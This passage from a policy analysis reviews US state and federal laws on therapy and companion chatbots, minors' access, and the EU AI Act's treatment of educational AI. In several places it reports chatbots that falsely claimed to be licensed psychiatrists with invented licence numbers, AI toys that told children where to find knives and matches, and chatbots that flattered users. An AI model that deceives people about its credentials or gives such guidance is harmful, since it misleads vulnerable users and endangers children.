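The announcement of the law also mentioned protecting the jobs of the state's mental health workers. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through a social workers' association, therefore represented a profession with something to gain. But he also made a serious argument that offering a bot to people with real mental health problems because of a workforce shortage is "such a privileged position", meaning that poorer patients would get software while richer ones kept their therapists.

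The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations, but it acts on complaints (IDFPR, 2025). A person whose chatbot gave bad advice may not know that the law exists, and someone who found the advice comforting has no reason to complain. Lopopolo's July 2026 survey of state enforcement mentions no fine in Illinois or Nevada. The cases it describes come from states that used older laws. Texas opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented characters. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator posing as a patient had chatted with a character called "Emilie" that claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help.

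Reporters then tried the same approach on other companion and role-playing sites. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter picked a ready-made character, or wrote a description to produce a doctor, then listed made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when the reporter asked. The reporter was looking for this behaviour, so the test can't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

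Pennsylvania's approach covers some of the chatbots that the state bans leave out, because it depends on what a chatbot tells a patient rather than on what its maker advertises. It doesn't cover a chatbot that talks with someone in distress without claiming to be a doctor.

### How many people already use general chatbots this way

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage seemed strongly attached to the chatbot. The law firm Steptoe puts that 0.15% at more than a million people, which implies at least 670 million weekly users. OpenAI drew the figure from conversations, so it doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit in a survey, though it relies on the company's own judgment of what counts as a sign.

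Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, write that more than a million people a week use general chatbots for emotional and mental health support. If that figure comes from OpenAI's disclosure about users who show signs of suicidal intent, it is far too low, because those users are only a small part of the people who ask a chatbot about anxiety or a break-up. Miers and Yeh also cite a survey of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92% of those users found it helpful. They may have found it helpful because it was good or because it was agreeable, and the survey can't show which.

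The usual evidence for adults is a *Harvard Business Review* ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI in 2025. The ranking doesn't show how many people use AI this way, so it can't be compared with the survey of young people.

### Did Ash's users move to ChatGPT?

No study shows that Illinois users moved from Ash to general chatbots. Gerke points out that people can use ChatGPT instead, and Ash's message implies that they do, but neither gives data on where users went.

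Any such movement was probably small. If Ash's 50,000 testers were all American and spread evenly, fewer than 2,000 of them lived in Illinois, which has just under 4% of the US population. Few other people there can have used the app in the week before the ban. Illinois has roughly 1.6 million people aged 12 to 21, and if 13% of them had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, that would be about 200,000. Most people in Illinois who talk to a chatbot about their mental health were probably already using a general one before the law and had never used a specialised app.

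The Illinois ban may matter more for products that people would have started using later. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing Illinois with Utah, where similar apps may operate if they follow the rules. They would need to survey the same people over a year or two about which tools they used and how they were feeling. Simply counting ChatGPT users wouldn't work, because use was growing everywhere.

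### Whether general chatbots are worse

The usual argument against the bans assumes that specialised apps are better than the general chatbots people use instead. In the notation of the reading-tutor example, a ban with no route to approval sets q, the chance that a specialised tool survives review, to zero. Such a ban helps the affected users only if b_g is greater than b_u, meaning that whatever they use instead is better for them than the unreviewed app. If they would otherwise use nothing, the ban helps them only if the app does harm.

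The best evidence for a specialised generative chatbot is the 2025 Dartmouth trial of Therabot, which researchers trained on examples they had written of good therapeutic responses. Participants had diagnoses of anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, those who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than those who did not, and rated it similar to a therapist. However, a person monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. The trial therefore tested Therabot with human supervision, which a free app with thousands of users may not have. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, called the results early and said larger studies were needed.

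The evidence for Ash is weaker. Slingshot studied 300 participants with researchers from New York University. STAT, as quoted by ClearHealthCosts (2026), reported that anxiety, depression and loneliness improved and that the app passed the researchers' safety tests. Slides on the FDA's website add that over ten weeks 72% of users became less lonely and 75% felt more connected socially. These figures describe changes among people who used Ash, some of whom may have improved anyway, because people often seek help when they feel worst. The Therabot team needed a comparison group for this reason.

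In tests from April 2025, researchers gave general chatbots prompts simulating mental health problems, and many of the chatbots failed to respond appropriately. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the results are a poor guide to what a user would get now. Miers and Yeh cite more encouraging work. In a UCLA study, language models detected forms of distress linked to suicide that existing methods often miss. In another study, of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. Those 30 were at most 3% of the sample, and everyone in it had chosen to use the product. Replika is also one of the products that gave White's colleagues a false medical licence number.

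The UCLA result can't settle how safe general chatbots are, because recognising distress in a piece of text is easier than responding well to a suicidal person over an hour's conversation. Therabot's trial compared it with no chatbot. The bans' effect on health depends on the difference between b_u and b_g, which neither result provides. The evidence gives a modest reason to prefer a supervised specialised tool over a general one, and much less reason to prefer an unsupervised app like Ash.

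### The dispute over liability

Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, both at the University of Akron, think regulators are about to damage general chatbots too. They argue that lawmakers assume chatbot companies must prevent suicide, which no company can always do. When a user dies, lawyers will trace the death to a conversation. Companies that fear this will have their chatbots give the number of the 988 crisis line at any mention of distress, or end the conversation. Some users already know the number and wanted something else from the chatbot. They may feel ashamed or rejected and stop confiding in anyone. Miers and Yeh also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk, because each attempt adds legal risk.

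Since November 2025, New York has required makers of companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service, and the state can fine them $15,000 a day for failing to do so, Lopopolo reports. This could encourage companies to refer users unnecessarily, because missing a sign can be expensive and an unnecessary referral costs them nothing.

Even a good detector would send most referrals to the wrong people, because suicidal intent is rare among users. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) show signs of suicidal intent, and its detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about one referral in eight would go to someone who showed these signs. If the company made its detector more sensitive to avoid fines, that share would fall further.

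That calculation supports Miers and Yeh on the number of unwanted referrals, but their conclusion also depends on those referrals doing real harm. They give reasons to expect harm, such as the frustration some people feel when offered a hotline, but no measurements from chatbots. A user who sees an unneeded phone number can usually ignore it and keep typing. Ending the conversation is more likely to do harm, but New York's law doesn't require that. Woebot offered crisis lines when it detected worrying language, which suggests a company may do this for clinical reasons without any threat of liability.

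Their claim about investment is harder to accept. Companies can reduce their legal risk by making chatbots respond better, so liability may encourage safety work as well as discourage it. They propose a liability shield modelled on the American law that protects websites from responsibility for what users post. This shield would remove that incentive for companies that already escape clinical review.

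People who want stricter duties for general products agree on less than they seem to. The Consumer Federation of America welcomed the Illinois ban, and had led a coalition that asked state and federal regulators to act against therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association wants federal rules that could limit marketing, require chatbots to disclose that they aren't medical providers, and make companies track and report users' suicidal thoughts. Ash's complaint could support tighter rules for ChatGPT or looser ones for Ash. For minors, California has gone further with a 2026 law that lets an injured child or a parent sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

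Applying Illinois's rule to ChatGPT would require it to refuse anyone who asked for help with depression. Wright points to a national shortage of therapists and high costs, and Miers and Yeh write that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Many of the people ChatGPT turned away would therefore get no help at all. If general chatbots help people even slightly, this version of equal treatment would do the most damage.

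Rules about what a chatbot does, such as a ban on claiming a licence or a requirement to respond properly in a crisis, avoid that problem and give a company less reason to change how it describes its product. Miers and Yeh cite, apparently with approval, the American Psychological Association's call to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Moen counts twelve companion chatbot laws in eleven states that require crisis referrals and a notice that the user is talking to an AI. But these laws also apply only to certain categories of chatbot. New York's covers bots built to act like a friend or romantic partner, so it may not cover a general assistant that people confide in.

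## Chatbots and users under 18

Whether Illinois's therapy ban applies depends on what a company offers its chatbot for. Newer American laws also depend on the user's age, and legislators wrote several of them after teenagers had died. After Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide, his family sued Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented characters. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, an article from the American digital rights group Public Knowledge, notes that the two suits make almost the same claims, including defective design and failure to warn users.

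Character.AI stopped offering teenagers its main product, while OpenAI and Google continued to serve minors. Legal and political pressure alone can't explain the difference, because all three companies faced similar lawsuits, the same mood in Congress and the same prospect of new laws.

### How many young people use chatbots

A 2025 Pew survey found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 28% used them almost daily, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. In a Common Sense Media survey that year, 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support (PYMNTS, *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors*, 2026).

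The share using companions can't be larger than the share using chatbots of any kind, so the two surveys must have measured different things. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, counted anyone who had tried a companion, while a little over half of the teenagers it surveyed used one regularly. The group also argues that many general chatbots have companion features, such as a personality and a memory of earlier conversations. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT could reasonably answer yes to both surveys.

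Teenagers who used companion chatbots socially often found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends, but roughly a third of teenage users reported bad experiences, such as feeling uncomfortable with the chatbot's behaviour or confiding a serious matter to it instead of to a person. Among children aged 8 or under, nearly one in three use AI. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of a bill, quotes these findings, which Common Sense Media and its allies gave to legislators in support of the bill.

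### One company leaves and two stay

After the Setzer lawsuit, Character.AI first gave under-18s a separate, more restrictive model, tools for their parents, and a system that intervened when a conversation turned to self-harm. Then, from 25 November 2025, it barred them from open-ended chat, though they could still make stories and videos on the site. The company said that regulators and journalists were asking how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly.

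OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers in September 2025, soon after the Raine family sued the company. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described such steps as a possible attempt to avoid federal rules. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off functions such as memory. In January 2026 the company began to roll out age prediction, which estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. Users it classifies as minors get a restricted mode with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and romantic role play, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers.

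OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort its users by age. In October 2025 Altman announced that it would relax restrictions for most adults and allow them to have erotic conversations after an age check. With separate rules for adults and minors, it could do this without dropping its younger users.

Google had already expanded its service for children. In spring 2025 it announced that under-13s could use its Gemini chatbot through Family Link, which parents use to manage a child's Google account, and suggested that they use it for homework and stories. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group critical of the industry, pointed out that Google appeared in court that same week as a defendant over chatbot harms. American privacy law requires parental consent for under-13s. Collecting it is too expensive for many free services, but Google already did so through Family Link.

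| Company | Under 13 | Aged 13 to 17 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No access | Stories and videos, no open-ended chat | November 2025 |
| OpenAI | No access | ChatGPT in a restricted mode, with optional parental controls | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Google | Gemini through an account a parent manages | Gemini through a teenager's account | Spring 2025 |

No law required Character.AI to close its chat to minors. California's first companion chatbot law didn't take effect until January 2026, and it let minors keep using such products. The most likely causes are liability and bad publicity, which both count as asymmetric scrutiny in the wide sense.

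The nature of the product probably mattered most. Character.AI sold open-ended conversation with characters, which was what the families objected to, so removing it for teenagers left them with a very different product. ChatGPT can still help teenagers with subjects such as algebra without offering romantic role play. Money also mattered. Public Knowledge argues that OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, could treat an occasional wrongful death suit as a nuisance, whereas a smaller company might not survive one.

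OpenAI continued to serve users under 18, and in October 2026 eight states sued it, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). Character.AI withdrew from serving them but still faced lawsuits over what had already happened. It and Google settled several lawsuits over chatbots around the start of 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

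### Where Character.AI's teenagers went

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows Character.AI's teenage users after November 2025. Some may have claimed to be adults, as many Australian children did to keep their social media accounts. Others may have moved to a rival companion site, switched to a general chatbot or lost interest.

Whether Character.AI's exit helped teenagers depends on where they went next. ChatGPT's restricted mode could be safer than the product they lost. But a teenager who moved to one of the companion sites where reporters found chatbots posing as doctors with false licence numbers would have lost the restricted model and parental tools that Character.AI had built. These small sites attract less attention from journalists and lawyers, so they have less reason to add such protections.

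Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, as Barnes and colleagues compared Australians on either side of 16, and ask both groups which chatbots they use. But they would need to find enough Character.AI users in each group, and the company holds the list of users.

### California's first law and a veto

On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243* that the law covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots that do only certain tasks. Because coverage depends on what the system can do, a company can't avoid the law by calling its chatbot a general assistant.

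California's companion chatbot law places light duties on operators. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, 2025) lists a notice that the user is talking to a machine, protocols against harmful content and yearly reports to the state's suicide prevention office. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and keep sexually explicit material from them. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry lobbying, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Banning minors would save a company little, since the extra duties cost little and apply only if it knows a user is a minor, which makes not learning users' ages the least expensive option.

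Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or putting flattery ahead of facts. He feared that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. The industry argued the same, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A general model might offer weight-loss tips that would help most people who asked but encourage a child's undisclosed eating disorder. Since no company could prove that its model would never do this, the industry argued, companies would have to shut out everyone under 18.

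The bill's supporters answered that they had already narrowed it to the worst behaviour, and that one of the two boys had died after using a general chatbot. His death is a fair reason to cover ChatGPT, but it doesn't answer the objection to the standard. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never write a particular thing, so a law that requires such a guarantee amounts to an age limit.

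### Adam's Law

The compromise came a year later. Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as the 2025 law but replaces its rules on known minors. A company that admits under-18s must:

- assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce them
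- submit to independent audits
- publish a child safety policy
- turn off long-term memory and notifications by default, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day
- if it finds a credible threat of suicide, tell a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line

Only a parent can change the default settings. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from, among other things, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, praising a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. An injured child or a parent can sue.

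The law treats specialised and general products more equally than the Illinois ban does. It bars companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless their makers designed them for that purpose and they are subject to both FDA device regulation and federal health privacy law. General tools such as ChatGPT are not exempt. However, the FDA has not authorised any generative product for a mental health condition, so a developer of a generative therapy chatbot for teenagers has no easy way to qualify.

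Most of these duties disappear if the company bans minors. It then has to determine users' ages and publish a short description of how it does so, but little else under the new chapter. On paper, a ban is by far the cheapest way to comply, so Newsom signed a law that creates the same incentive he had cited in his veto. But the vetoed bill required a result nobody could guarantee, while Adam's Law requires reasonable measures, so a company that wants teenage customers can keep them if it pays for the work.

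OpenAI supported the law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. OpenAI had already built age prediction, parental controls and a restricted mode, so complying required less new work from it than from a start-up.

Adam's Law also addresses the advantage companies had in not knowing a user's age. A separate California law will require operating systems and app stores to pass on each user's age bracket, and a chatbot company must either use it or give all its users the protections meant for children. Few general services are likely to choose the second option, because adults would face the two-hour limit until the company knew they were adults.

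### New York's twelve banned features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a different kind of law on 28 October 2026, one that bans design features rather than requiring audits or risk assessments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative system that people use in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes ChatGPT and Gemini. The law exempts tools for a company's own staff. It also exempts customer service bots and research and technical assistants, but only if they cannot respond on any other topic.

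A company may not give a minor a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. Some are obvious, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Others are common in ordinary conversation:

- suggesting that it feels human emotions
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- giving personal opinions
- flattering the user
- using health or other personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session

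The company can offer these features only to users it has verified are adults. It can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult, though it can accept a user's claim to be a child. So not knowing users' ages doesn't help the company here either, because it must leave the features out for anyone it hasn't checked. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous.

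The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The text does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company earned a hypothetical $20 a year from each teenager, one maximum penalty would equal a year's income from 1,250 of them.

New York doesn't require companies to exclude minors, and a company could instead build them a plainer version. But New York leaves less room for mistakes than California. California forbids only praise "disproportionate to the context" and requires only reasonable measures against it, while New York bans flattery without either qualification. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom Levy interviewed, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company that can't answer that question may decide not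 to serve teenagers in New York.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned of the same chilling effect in Sepe (2026), *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, and asked the state to protect only children under 13. Federal privacy law uses that threshold, so companies already have systems built around it. But Setzer and Raine, whose deaths prompted the laws, were 14 and 16, so the change would have excluded teenagers their age from the protections.

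### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make chatbots remind users that they aren't talking to a human. Companies that offered minors sexually explicit chatbots could face criminal penalties.

The bill's effect on general chatbots depends on how broadly the ban applies. Public Knowledge reads the bill as covering any chatbot whose responses its developer has not fully predetermined, which would bar minors from ChatGPT and nearly all similar products. PYMNTS, writing after a Senate committee had considered the bill, describes restrictions on companions that simulate relationships. Under that narrower reading, OpenAI could probably keep its teenage users if it prevented ChatGPT from acting as a friend or partner. Under either reading,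 the bill would require companies that make companion chatbots to exclude minors.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, but it was still not law in late November. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that senators hoped to pass child-safety measures as part of the yearly defence bill. The measure she describes is separate from the GUARD Act and would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

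Senators have also proposed milder alternatives. The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require parental controls. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff announced in June 2026, would set safety and privacy duties for chatbot providers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

| Law or bill | Chatbots covered | Duties towards minors | Is excluding minors the cheapest way to comply? |
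|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Those able to meet social needs | Notices, breaks, no explicit material | No, the duties were light |
| Adam's Law, California, 2026 | The same | Risk assessments, audits, time limits, parental controls | Usually, but large firms can afford to stay |
| S 9051, New York, 2026 | Almost any generative chatbot | None of twelve features | Often, because the bans are broad and vague |
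| GUARD Act, federal bill | Disputed | No AI companions at all | Exclusion is the requirement |

### Google and the wording of chatbot laws

State legislatures introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, JCOTS reports. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation published in September, reports that Google has been helping to write the laws while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies want rules that exempt some of their key products.

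An exemption like this could bring back the asymmetry that the broader definitions were meant to remove. A law could impose duties on small companies that run sites like Character.AI while exempting a large company whose general assistant has many more young users.

Small differences in wording can have much the same effect. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares similar bills in several states. Hawaii's bill requires disclosures only if a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and the duties in Arizona's cover only minors who hold an account. Some safety advocates call this a loophole, because a child who uses a free chatbot without signing in would get no protection even if the company could guess the child's age. Australia's social media law has a similar gap for children who watch without logging in.

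Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes that federal law require guidelines for how AI interacts with minors, disclosures that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a protocol that pauses conversations about self-harm and directs the user to help. None of these would bar minors from chatbots. That suits Google, which has child users on Family Link, but it is also a reasonable position for anyone who thinks excluding minors does more harm than good. The proposals are better evidence of which rules Google would accept than of what children need.

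### Tutors and toys

A company with a general-purpose chatbot can avoid most of the duties by turning minors away, but a company that makes tutors for children would lose its whole market. Published estimates of what the new laws will cost such companies are lacking, so the figures here are invented. If the assessments, audits and parental controls for California cost $1 million a year and each child brings in $20 a year, the company needs 50,000 child users to cover the cost.

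A general chatbot with a million users, 30,000 of them under 18, would earn $600,000 from those minors. Excluding them would leave it $400,000 a year better off, before the cost of checking ages, and it would keep its 970,000 adult users. A tutoring company with 30,000 child users would have to raise its price above $33 or shut down. A company with five million young users would spend only 1% of the income they bring in. Under the same law, the tutoring company, which built its product for children, would be in the worst position.

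The tutor could avoid the restrictions by sticking to its subject. California's definition leaves out chatbots that do only certain tasks, and one that only teaches fractions is unlikely to meet a user's social needs. Even if the law covered it, Adam's Law doesn't count information needed for educational settings as long-term memory. A tutor in New York might not fit the exemptions, and the ban on using personal information from earlier sessions could be a problem if a court counted a child's reading difficulties as personal information. A tutor that says it is the child's teacher might also be claiming the role of an authority figure.

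The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier draft on these grounds, saying its definition would cover homework, reading and accessibility tools. The final definition is still broad enough to include many of them. A company could seek an exemption by making its tutor unable to discuss anything but its subject, but that is difficult because developers can't fully predict a language model's replies. Disabled children could therefore lose a reading tutor they might have used, while a large company could afford to keep offering them a stripped-down general chatbot.

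California has temporarily ordered companies out of the market for children's chatbot toys. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed SB 867, which bans the sale and manufacture of toys with companion chatbots until 1 January 2031, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). The ban covers toys for under-16s and passed both houses unanimously, according to Kantra's *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16* (2026). The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, cited tests in which AI toys discussed sexual subjects in depth and told children where to find knives and matches. Padilla wanted a pause to write safety rules before the products spread.

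No toymaker can pass a review during the ban, however safe its toy. A child can still use Gemini through a parent's account, so the law is stricter on a product built for children than on a general one that children use. But a four-year-old who doesn't get a talking bear will probably play with an ordinary one, so the ban carries little risk of pushing small children toward general chatbots. The toys' test results were also bad enough to justify some delay. The case for a ban is weaker for a 14-year-old, who can easily use a general chatbot.

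### The dispute over shutting minors out

Public Knowledge's best argument is that an age limit replaces the duty to make a product safe if a company can do as it likes once it has excluded children. The group would rather hold companies responsible for harm to any user, and it prefers a modified chatbot for teenagers to a law that blocks them. It also thinks broad age limits would deprive minors of useful ways to learn and express themselves.

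The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, opposes banning minors from chatbots and would rather trust parents. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a child's device, which apps with age-restricted content would have to check. Adults would then not have to prove their age to every chatbot. She also opposes time limits, but wants companies to deal with children's conversations about suicide, and wants definitions with clear exceptions. California's age brackets work in a similar way, except that companies must use them whether or not a parent has asked for protection.

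An optional flag would help the children of attentive parents most. Many parents helped their children get around Facebook's age limit, and Australian parents became less aware of their children's social media use after the ban. Raine's parents learned only after his death what he had discussed with ChatGPT.

Matthew and Maria Raine support Adam's Law. In *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, they say that companies released powerful products to children with "vastly inadequate protections". Common Sense Media helped develop the New York law and sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed. These campaigners can point out that OpenAI added its parental controls only after a family sued, which suggests that voluntary action comes late. JCOTS draws a similar lesson from social media, where it found companies' voluntary promises largely ineffective.

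Legislators disagree about excluding minors from chatbots more than their near-unanimous votes suggest. Hawley and Blumenthal would accept excluding them from companion chatbots. Newsom argued in his veto message that teenagers can't prepare for a world full of AI if the law keeps them from using it. Padilla and his co-authors tried to satisfy both sides by allowing access under strict conditions. Padilla wants the state to avoid "another repeat of the social media disaster", in which rules arrived after the products had spread.

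JCOTS questions the dividing line between minors and adults. It found cases of serious harm in both groups, but little scientific evidence about minors specifically and little proof that any one design feature causes harm across a population. It also concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and general chatbots used for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. Its report therefore recommends that Virginia reduce extreme harms for all users and make companies disclose more. Companies could not avoid such duties by turning teenagers away, so they would have less reason to do so.

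## The EU AI Act and AI companies' own rules for sensitive uses

The American chatbot laws each cover one type of product, such as companions or therapy apps, and legislators have struggled to define these types. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, instead covers almost all AI. It sorts systems mainly by declared purpose, which makes it useful for checking whether a specialised tool faces a burden that a general tool with the same users avoids. AI companies also set their own rules, which their customers must follow regardless of what the law requires.

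### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems, including ordinary chatbots, mainly have to make clear that they are AI. The Act does not regulate most other systems.

A system can be high-risk in either of two ways:

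- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU law requires an outside body to check before sale. Many medical devices are in this position.
- Its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services. Deciding who gets public benefits is on the list, and so is scoring people for credit.

The Act calls a system's maker the provider and an organisation that uses it, such as a school, the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy. For educational uses, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets these requirements, so a high-risk product can reach children without a regulator examining it first.

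The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. A model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, is the underlying technology, and a system is a product built on it. Model companies must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most capable models must also test for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

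General developers therefore face scrutiny in Europe, but for different risks. A model company could meet every duty in that chapter without finding out whether its model marks a 12-year-old's essay fairly.

### Who marks the essay

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give detailed examples from schools and distinguish assessment that leads to a grade or qualification from feedback that helps a pupil improve. Only the first makes a system high-risk under the heading of evaluating learning outcomes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

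| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade | Yes | The marks can affect a pupil's future education |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help teachers decide grades | Yes | Its feedback influences the final grade |
| Tutor that gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty | No | It supports learning and decides nothing |
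| Companion for pupils with dyslexia, autism or ADHD | No | Teachers use its output to plan support, not to grade |
| Program that averages marks already given | No | It does only a narrow calculation |

Suppose a company sells schools a tutoring system that marks essays, and the marks count towards pupils' final grades. This purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but proposing a mark for an essay is more than that. Having a teacher approve every mark doesn't exempt the company either, because human oversight is one of the duties for a high-risk system and doesn't remove the others. The company must assess and document the product. A state school must also assess the product's effect on its pupils' rights before using it, and Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January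 2027.

A pupil might also paste the same essay into a general chatbot at home and ask for a mark. The two products might run on the same model and give the same answer, but under the draft guidelines, a system that pupils choose to use for informal learning is not high-risk unless the learning leads to a recognised qualification. This difference is reasonable because a wrong mark on a practice essay may waste an evening, while a wrong final grade can lose somebody a university place.

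The reading tutor for disabled children is in an even better position. The European Commission describes a very similar tool, a companion that reads text aloud and adjusts fonts for a pupil with dyslexia, and treats it as outside the high-risk class. The tutor's maker would avoid the AI Act's heaviest duties, provided the tool doesn't grade anyone. So the first step of the claim, that the specialised tool bears a heavier burden, mostly fails for this product.

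But if the maker sold the software as a treatment for dyslexia, the EU's medical device rules and the high-risk duties could both apply. Another entry on the list covers systems that assess what level of education a pupil should receive, and the draft gives the example of recommending extra reading support for a pupil with dyslexia. A tutor could therefore switch a child to an easier text, but one that recommends moving the child to a support class may be high-risk. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the tutor can't watch a child's face for signs of boredom.

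The risk of displacement is greater among teachers. A teacher with thirty essays to mark could use an approved grading system, if the school has bought one, or paste them all into a general chatbot, and the marks would count in both cases.

### When a company's terms exclude grading

A chatbot company could try to avoid responsibility for this by forbidding customers to grade pupils with its product. The draft guidelines accept such an exclusion only if the company is consistent about it. If the company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones, as part of the system's purpose and the system as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the forbidden use, for instance by showing a teacher marking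 homework with the chatbot.

This draft is stricter than the American approach to general chatbots that make no health claims. If the final version keeps this wording, every company with a general chatbot in Europe will have to either clearly exclude the listed uses or take on the duties of a high-risk provider. Excluding them is much cheaper, as banning under-13s was for Facebook. Many people may ignore the exclusion, as many children ignored Facebook's ban.

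A customer who ignores a clear exclusion can become responsible. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A small firm that turned a general chatbot into a marking service would have to assess and document it as if it had built the whole system.

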